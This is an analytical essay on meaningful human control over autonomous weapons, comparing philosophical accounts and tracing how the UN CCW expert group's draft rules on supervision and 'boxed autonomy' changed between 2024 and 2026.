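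The weakness of the model is that medical directives often do not work. Devitt reports extensive evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and few people can anticipate the choices that will arise. She warns that anyone planning to use autonomous systems in a confusing conflict should take this evidence seriously. She answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

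Two differences make the military case harder. Unlike a patient, who writes a directive about her own body, a commander writes one about people who never agreed to it. Devitt acknowledges part of this difference, noting that the commander risks legal liability and moral injury but not usually her life. Also, a doctor or relative at the bedside who sees that circumstances have changed can ask what the patient would have wanted, while the munition behind the ridge can only compare its sensor readings with its instructions. Devitt argues that if a use is justified, a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it. She does not claim that her directive would justify any particular weapon.

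### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a more demanding account. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this theory to processes that run partly through machines and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

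The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They explain it with the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose a soldier uses a sensor to check whether children are near a target. The sensor tracks the truth only if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were not. One correct report is not enough to show this. They describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

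The example suggests a danger in relying on a box. In an empty desert, a munition that attacks anything hot and large will hit only tanks. Its record will look excellent only because the commander chose a place with nothing else to hit.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as when a driver too drunk to control the car is still responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. In the same way, we can trace a commander's responsibility for a strike to her decision to launch.

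But the same person must have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets the condition, even though both mean well, which is a serious problem for the view that judgement can be spread over a weapon's life. Devitt's directive might help, since the commander would have to study the weapon with the people who know it before signing.

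Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with defenders of planning that a controller does not have to be close to the effects in space or time. They disagree with Roorda, who argued that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough to keep autonomous weapons under control. Commanders would have to judge how robust the software is, how exposed it is to tampering and whether it can comply with the law in a particular place, and an official duty to judge these things does not mean that they can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the robots of 2018 would not be under meaningful control if they started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. They leave open the possibility that future weapons could be, if technology and institutions improve and the weapons are used in the right kind of operation.

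Wood objects that weapons never respond to moral reasons and that no law requires them to. The thermostat's owner controls it even though it does not know why he wants a warm room. This objection partly fails, because the tracking condition applies to the whole system of people, interfaces and machines. A rifle cannot respond to moral reasons, but a soldier can lower it when an enemy surrenders. For boxed autonomy, the relevant system is the commander, her limits and her munition. She can respond to almost any reason before launch, but afterwards the system can respond only to what the munition's sensors and software can detect.

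### Rules that vary with the mission

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher who belong to ICRAC, call the wider loop overly permissive. Planning may be adequate for targets that people know about and can map in advance, but it is much less helpful for targets of opportunity, which nobody has identified at launch. A state owes care to civilians throughout an attack, and a force that gives up all influence after launch loses the means of providing that care. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the ICRC, which said in 2019 that control in the wider loop does not adequately capture what humanitarian law requires.

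They derive their own standard from three jobs that a human controller should do: act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. Under boxed autonomy, the person who decides to launch can arguably do the last two. But that person cannot act as a fail-safe, because any failure that matters happens when nobody is in contact with the weapon.

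Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the opposite extreme, a single strict rule for every weapon, because it could ban defences such as Phalanx that few people object to. They propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon behaves, and the "then" part sets the human role, using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels. By default a person must choose each target, though software may suggest some, and states could agree on exceptions. The table applies their proposals to weapons and missions like those discussed so far.

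| Use | Features that matter | Least human role |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx protecting a crewed ship | Defends an occupied vessel | Watch, with a veto |
| Autonomous weapon sent against bunkers already on a map | Planners know the targets | Approve each attack |
| Autonomous weapon hunting crewed tanks in empty desert | No civilians, but crews may surrender | Approve each attack |
| Munition behind the ridge, or a Harpy | Loiters and looks for targets of opportunity | Choose each target |

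None of these uses permits boxed autonomy, since even a veto needs a live connection. The rules are sensibly stricter for a weapon that roams than for one that guards a ship. However, the levels mainly record who selects a target, not who can react to a change. A cruise missile with no link, aimed at a building that planners have picked, appears to meet the highest level because a person selected the target and started the attack. If a family takes shelter in the building during the flight, nobody can stop the strike. An autonomous weapon sent against the same building would need someone to confirm, just before the strike, that nothing had changed. If a human fail-safe is essential, the missile should need one too.

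### Civilians who arrive after launch

Suppose the commander behind the ridge launches her munition, knowing that it can mistake a tractor for a tank. Twenty minutes later, refugees drive tractors onto a road inside the rectangle, and the munition attacks one, killing four people. She could not see them or stop the attack. Whether she controlled the weapon, whether she is to blame for the deaths, and whether she was justified in launching are questions that can have different answers, and the answers depend partly on what she knew. Perhaps recent photographs and weeks of reports gave no sign that civilians would come. Perhaps a report on her desk warned that a nearby town was about to fall, but she had not read it. Or perhaps she had read it and launched anyway because she did not care who used the road.

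| What she knew | Control, on Wood's view | Control, on the tracking condition | To blame? | Justified in launching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of civilians | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not | Possibly |
| A warning she had not read | Yes, but she used it negligently | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| A warning she ignored | Yes, but she used it criminally | Yes | Yes | No |

On the tracking condition, the callous commander has firmer control than the careful one, whose munition cannot respond to her wish to spare refugees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. They describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law to gain an advantage, and conclude that she controls it because it responds to her reasons, bad as they are. This result is less strange if control means that a weapon does what its user wants. But then control cannot be what makes an attack acceptable,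 and neither they nor Wood thinks it is.

In the case of the careful commander, the disagreement is about how to treat unlikely events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsupervised munition has a well-chosen box where civilians appear in 1% of searches, and it attacks them every time. A supervised munition searches farmland, where civilians appear in 30% of searches, but its supervisor notices and stops 60% of the attacks. The supervised munition still attacks civilians in 12% of searches, compared with 1% for the unsupervised one. Wood can fairly say that the commander with the better box has more control over what happens.

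A defender of the tracking condition considers only the searches in which civilians appear. The supervisor saves them in 60% of these searches, and the box saves them in none. Nozick's test concerns what the system would do *if* civilians were there, however unlikely that is. A tight box makes civilians less likely to be there but doesn't change what the munition would do to them.

However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not apply this test rigidly. They suggest that people could keep a driverless car under meaningful control, even if it cannot deal safely with pedestrians, by giving it a separate lane. The car would still hit a pedestrian who got into the lane. They must therefore accept that restricting a machine's surroundings can make up for what the machine cannot do, which is close to the case for the box. But a barrier along the lane keeps pedestrians out, while the commander's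 rectangle only confines the munition. Refugees can still enter the rectangle, so she is relying on a prediction about their movements, and they may be fleeing because of the fighting she is part of.

Wood writes that everything a weapon brings about remains the doing of the people whose will it extends. The four deaths are the commander's doing in every version, but she is to blame only if she did something wrong. AIV and CAVV apply a similar idea to criminal law. They suggest that a commander may be reckless if she accepts a significant risk that the weapon will fail and cause a serious violation of the law. The commander who had no sign of civilians may have taken no such risk.

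In her case there may be nobody to blame. This can happen with any weapon, though critics often count it against autonomous ones. A gunner who takes every precaution may still kill someone who runs into the street after he fires. The worrying gap in responsibility arises when programmers and commanders could have prevented the deaths but each group left the job to the other.

Whether she was justified in launching depends on what she could have known, what the tanks threatened and what else she could have used, not on how things turned out. If she ignored the warning, she was wrong to launch even if the refugees happened to take another road. Wood's conclusion, if correct, removes one objection to her choice but does not provide a reason for it. The legal duty to cancel an attack remains a separate problem.

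The case becomes much harder for Wood if a scout radios the commander five minutes before the strike to say that refugees are on the road. She now wants to stop the munition but has no way to send it a command, so it continues to carry out a decision she no longer supports. Wood can reply that circumstances may change even while a bullet is in the air. That is true, but she would have about a second to change her mind after firing a bullet, and may have forty minutes after launching the munition. He has to concede that an unsupervised weapon extends a past decision, and that the longer it searches, the more likely its user is to have reasons to call it off. His own demand for narrow time limits suggests that he would accept this.

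The scout's call also shows that the critics want someone to be able to act on new information. A supervisor with three seconds and a confusing screen may be no more able to do that than the commander behind the ridge, so the critics have to concede that a human presence does not guarantee this ability. They also have to concede that several widely accepted weapons do not allow it, and that a commander without it may still have chosen as well as anyone could.

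The two sides come closest to agreeing on very small boxes. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat full autonomy as incompatible with meaningful control, but in later work they allow an exception for boxed autonomy, where the area and time are so limited that targeting decisions can reliably be traced to a person. A five-minute search of a valley that a drone has just photographed might qualify, and Wood's conditions would often lead to the same limits. The two sides would still disagree about who may decide that a box is small enough. Wood relies on a competent commander acting in good faith, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose each target until states had agreed on an exception.

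## The United Nations talks: limits, supervision or both

Amoroso and Tamburrini would let states agree on exceptions to strict human control, and Geneva is where states could do so. Delegates there have long disagreed about whether an autonomous weapon needs a supervisor as well as limits. In their 2020 report for SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues distinguished three kinds of control:

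1. Control over the weapon's parameters restricts its task, its targets, and the area and time in which it operates. It also includes ways to deactivate the weapon.
2. Control over the environment means using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates.
3. Control through human–machine interaction lets the user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

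Boxed autonomy includes control over the weapon's parameters and environment but not human supervision. Those controls are also incomplete, because after launch the commander cannot keep civilians out of the area or deactivate the munition herself.

The report calls for a combination of all three kinds, though it doesn't show that every attack needs a supervisor. Under its legal test, users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and be able to limit them as the law requires. A weapon that searches an empty valley for five minutes might pass that test without supervision. The report adds that ethical concerns may justify stricter requirements, especially for weapons used against people.

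The ICRC was firmer in its own recommendations of May 2021, asking states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, as well as effective human supervision and timely intervention. Operators cannot supervise a munition in this way if they have no communications link to it, however tight the limits set before launch.

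The ICRC has since concentrated on other demands. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding two provisions to the draft then under discussion. One would ban weapons that target people, and the other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Neither would require a human supervisor. The ICRC may still want supervision in a treaty, but it described the draft as a sufficient basis to start negotiations.

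### What the December 2025 draft required

From 2024 to 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts had a mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as delegations commented.

Its main phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Judgement covers decisions such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Control covers the means of making the weapon's effects match those decisions. "Context-appropriate" means that how much of each is needed, and when, depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings.

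The phrase leaves open whether anyone must watch the weapon. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that in den Bosch raised this with delegates in June 2025. He asked whether people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selected a target. If they can, boxed autonomy may count as context-appropriate.

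The December 2025 draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems points towards that answer. It treats human judgement and control as necessary for using these weapons lawfully, then lists measures through which states "should ensure" both.

| Subject | Measure in the draft | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Recommended |
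| Awareness before launch | Have a person assess the legal obligations, test the weapon and train its users | Recommended |
| Awareness during the operation | No specific measure | Neither required nor recommended |
| Intervention | Make timely deactivation possible "and/or" build in self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Recommended, but people need not be able to intervene |
| Changes to the mission | Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own parameters without human intervention | Recommended |

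These measures omit the words "where feasible", but "should" gives states similar freedom. The most important wording for boxed autonomy is "and/or", because it lets an army fit a self-destruct timer instead of an abort command. The draft also recommends understandable interfaces, which would help a supervisor but would not require anyone to supervise.

The draft is stricter about foreseeing the results of an attack. It prohibits the use of a weapon if users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. A commander who knew almost nothing about a valley could not meet that condition, even if her munition stayed inside its rectangle. But the condition covers only what she can foresee at launch, so it does not require her to observe anything afterwards.

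Without the measure on changes to the mission, the weapon could replace the careful limits a commander had set.

### How the wording changed

Earlier drafts were stricter on unsupervised weapons. The July 2024 draft, which Article 36 (2024) quotes, also counted a weapon as autonomous if it required only nominal human input after activation, so an army could not have avoided the rules by giving an operator a token role. Article 36 welcomed this sentence as a way to close loopholes, but the December 2025 draft does not contain it.

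The November 2024 version went further and, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. Depending on what that phrase meant, the prohibition could have banned boxed autonomy outright. The December 2025 draft has no such prohibition. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that a list of measures for ensuring control does not make clear that weapons lacking control are forbidden.

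The December draft by in den Bosch also moved the phrase from the section on existing humanitarian law to the section on rules specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Earlier that year, Article 36 (2025) had called the link between human control and compliance with the law central to the text. The December draft kept that link, but the move made it easier for a government to argue that human control is a policy rather than an existing legal requirement.

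| Version | Main change | Consequence for boxed autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Covered weapons that need only nominal human input after activation | Token supervision would not have exempted a weapon |
| November 2024 | Prohibited use without context-appropriate control and judgement | Possible ban |
| December 2025 | Had no such prohibition, and accepted self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation | Limits could be enough |
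| July 2026 | Stated that control need not be constant and direct, and dropped the restriction to objects military by nature | Supervision less necessary, and more kinds of target |
| Chair's suggestions, September 2026 | Described control as direct or indirect, and dropped the limit on the number of engagements | Judgement before launch could be enough, with one limit fewer |

Not all the changes favoured unsupervised weapons. Human Rights Watch had complained that the December draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users. The July 2026 draft required the weapon's operation to have these qualities. Traceability may be the hardest for an unsupervised munition to provide, because the munition destroys itself and sends back no data.

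### The dispute over "throughout the operation"

In early September 2026, with days left in the Group's mandate, delegates debated whether limits set before launch can replace human supervision. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one session, records most of the arguments. The chair had suggested that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the expected effects of the attack that it will comply with humanitarian law. A commander could make that determination before launch.

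Ireland proposed a stricter version that accepted indirect control but would have required people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". The munition behind the ridge would not meet this requirement, because its commander could not stop the attack after launch, even after deciding that it should stop.

Singapore replied that Ireland's wording implied constant human control and contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of an air-defence weapon facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. But the crews of Phalanx and Patriot can switch their weapons off, so Ireland's wording could allow those systems if "capacity" meant the power to deactivate them rather than to approve every interception.

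Finland objected that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. That point comes a few seconds before impact for a supervised Harop, but at launch, perhaps an hour before impact, for the munition behind the ridge. The objection counts against requiring that people be able to intervene until the last instant, but much less against requiring that they be able to intervene during a long search.

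Finland added that a weapon's own software could abort an attack at any point, though software could not act on a warning that reached only the commander.

Norway tried to save Ireland's proposal by narrowing it. In Norway's reading, nobody has to control the weapon constantly, but whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time. Norway thought a judgement before activation would sometimes be enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires reassessment as circumstances change.

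This narrower rule would allow an artillery shell but probably not a nine-hour search. It does not specify how long a weapon may search before someone must be able to intervene, so states would still have to argue about each weapon.

#### Care and capacity

Pakistan explained most clearly what was at stake by distinguishing care from capacity. Care is a standard of conduct, which a commander meets by studying the area and setting sensible limits, while capacity is the ability to act. If the text required only care, a state could decide in good faith that an attack would be lawful, and the text would require nothing more of it if the weapon then did something else.

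The distinction also explains a dispute over word order. The chair had changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because people were likely to read the old order as requiring continuing control over the weapon. It argued that people can exercise judgement through design, operational limits, planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Pakistan feared that the new order detached "human" from "control", as if a machine could control itself. Finland's statement that afternoon gave some grounds for this fear by referring to the "self-control of the system".

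The United Kingdom proposed a middle position in which people make the legally important judgements, then apply them through control measures for both the weapon and its surroundings. This is close to Wood's account of control through limits. It does not answer Pakistan's question, because these measures may or may not include a way to stop the weapon.

The ICRC's delegate told the Group that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. On this view, supervision is one way to control effects, and very tight limits set before launch might be another. But the ICRC insisted that the listed measures were a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though their details would vary. Israel and Canada regarded the measures as tools that a state may choose from. Bangladesh warned that this approach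 would make essential safeguards optional.

### States and campaigners

The dispute over supervision is separate from the dispute over whether new rules should be binding. For example, several governments seem to want a treaty that permits boxed autonomy.

| State | Binding rules | Control during the operation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | Measures taken before use can give effect to human judgement |
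| Russia | Opposed | Each state should choose its own form of control |
| Israel | Opposed | No need for continuous supervision |
| China | Supported new law in 2021, but only on use | Control is essential but need not be constant |
| Germany | Wants a strict timetable for them | Constant physical control is not always needed |
| Ireland | Proposed negotiating them | People must keep the capacity to act throughout |
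| Pakistan | Supported new law in 2021 | Supports Ireland's wording |

Like Directive 3000.09, the American position in Geneva relies on judgement before launch. Just before the November conference, the United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). American diplomats had made a similar proposal for a code of conduct in 2021. Guidelines could recommend supervision, but armies would have no legal duty to follow them.

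Russia told a September meeting that human control is an important way to ensure compliance with the law, and that states should choose its forms and methods. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of that meeting, also records Russia's view that there is no convincing case for new restrictions. Under that policy, Russia could say that a V2U with no communication equipment is under human control because someone programmed it, and the statement sets no test that others could use to dispute this.

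China's position is harder to classify. It wanted human control at the centre of the text and supported returning to the original word order. But it objected to naming scale, duration and geographical scope as limits, preferring to mention only the types of target. It also wanted developers to include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". China's amendments would therefore have weakened the box without requiring anyone to supervise the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China among the forty countries then seeking new law, but notes that its support covered only use.

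Germany's positions show most clearly that the two disputes are separate. WGCU lists Germany, France, Italy and at least 47 other states as wanting a strict timetable for binding rules. But Germany also raised concerns about Ireland's wording, and Finland said it shared them. Germany had earlier joined eight other states in a commentary that read "constant care" as indirectly requiring supervision and an ability to intervene. These positions are compatible if the ability to intervene need not last until the end of every operation, which is roughly Norway's reading.

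Ukraine has more reason than most states to want drones that work without a link, but it did not oppose the chair's text. It supported the requirement that people determine from the expected effects that an attack will be lawful, and resisted attempts to remove it. It also defended the list of measures, arguing that they have parallels in the law of 1907. Ukraine could still use an unsupervised drone in a small area under these provisions, but its army would have to judge the likely effects first.

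Campaigners would go further than any of these drafts. Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, with restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch also wants an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful control, and has said that the idea matters more than the exact term. Both organisations would forbid a weapon confined to a small box if it were used against people. Their main demands do not specify whether control can be meaningful without supervision, so it is unclear whether they would forbid such a weapon if it were used against tanks.

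Some of the missing safeguards have wider support. The ICRC, Nigeria, Norway, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements. Norway explained that requiring fresh authorisation after a certain number of attacks would keep a weapon's results close to the commander's intentions. The limit adds nothing for a munition that destroys itself in its only attack, but it would matter a great deal for a reusable drone that could strike ten vehicles in one flight, because a mistake in the target profile could affect all ten strikes.

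### The decisions of 2026

On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. He had removed a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully. Some delegations had objected to "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. Switzerland and Austria accepted the new draft as a minimum, according to the United Nations' record for that day, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States thought the remaining work was mainly to state the law accurately and to mark clearly what was not law.

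The dropped paragraph would have made states consider whether they could lawfully use munitions without communication links before buying them, as parties to Additional Protocol I must already do when they review new weapons. It would not have stopped an army from buying such munitions.

The Group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date was 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. In March, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

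Meanwhile, support for a treaty was growing. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that, in September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than seventy, 66 of them parties to the Convention. That was just over half of the Convention's 128 members, but it works by consensus, so a majority cannot start negotiations.

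The General Assembly does vote, and in October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution that 163 states supported. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the ICRC describing the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Committee resolutions go on to the full Assembly, but remain recommendations even if adopted there. The vote shows that most governments want negotiations, but not how many would require human supervision, since Germany and Ireland can both support a treaty while disagreeing about supervision.

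The Convention's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November until early on 21 November. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Ireland, had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and about 100 states supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. LB.ua, citing *The Guardian*, reports that Russia also obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks.

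The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The conference did not decide whether limits can replace supervision, so the experts can return to Ireland's proposal before 2028.

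States that want supervision could also negotiate their own treaty outside the Convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. They could adopt Ireland's wording without Israel's consent. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and those most determined to use unsupervised weapons would probably stay out. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

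### A small box under the current text

In one example, a munition searches a small valley for tanks for five minutes. A drone has just photographed the valley, and no civilians appear in the pictures. The munition can attack once and has no radio link. If it finds no tanks, it disarms itself and crashes.

The Group's text covers this munition. In a statement recorded by the United Nations on 4 September, in den Bosch said that a system is not exempt if people choose a class of targets and the system picks the objects within it. He contrasted this with a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. That distinction resembles the American one between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. But he also said that classification depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. A Harop with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to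 be covered even if its user meant to select every target, whereas under the American directive it could count as semi-autonomous.

The munition would satisfy the December measures fairly easily. The commander and her lawyer can assess the attack before launch, and she can anticipate its effects from the photographs. Her limits cover the target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The munition cannot alter them, and its self-disarming mechanism satisfies the "and/or" clause. Engineers would need to show that it recognises tanks reliably and that users understand what else might fit its target profile.

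The adopted report probably leads to the same result. When in den Bosch presented it the following week, he described a requirement for control and human judgement, an explanation of how people exercise them, and measures to reduce risk, but he mentioned no duty to supervise. Because the report needed consensus, Ireland's full wording could have stayed in only if Singapore, Finland and Israel had withdrawn their objections. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye put on record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control at every phase, and that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters a person had authorised beforehand. That is one government's interpretation, but nothing in the chair's presentation contradicts it.

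Norway's version would make the five-minute search harder to approve, though perhaps not impossible. If a family drove into the valley after three minutes and the commander learned of it, she would need to apply a new judgement but would be unable to. A lenient reader could answer that, as with a shell, no useful reassessment is likely in so short a time. That answer would be hard to defend under Ireland's version, because she could not act at any point in the flight.

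The text gives much less guidance about larger boxes. As the ICRC's delegate pointed out, the measures set no maximum area or time. Whether the munition behind the ridge, with its fifty square kilometres and forty minutes, is lawful depends on whether its commander can anticipate and limit the effects, and her own side is the first to judge that. The same applies to a nine-hour Harpy mission. A cautious army might refuse both missions, while another might trust its intelligence reports and approve both. States could reduce this difference by agreeing on numerical limits, as they did for drifting mines in 1907 and scattered mines in 1996.

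The text also contains no specific ban on using the munition against people. If the target profile matched soldiers instead of tanks, the commander would have to rely on the general rules on distinction and surrender. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against people who are wounded or surrendering. Its proposed provision would prohibit the search even if the valley were tiny and every civilian had left.

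The report creates no binding obligations, and the 2028 instrument may not either. A small change in wording could still reverse the result. If the experts replaced "and/or" with "and" in the December clause on deactivation, a weapon would need both a timely way for people to deactivate it and a mechanism to disable itself. The munition has only the self-disabling mechanism, so it would fail however small the valley was.
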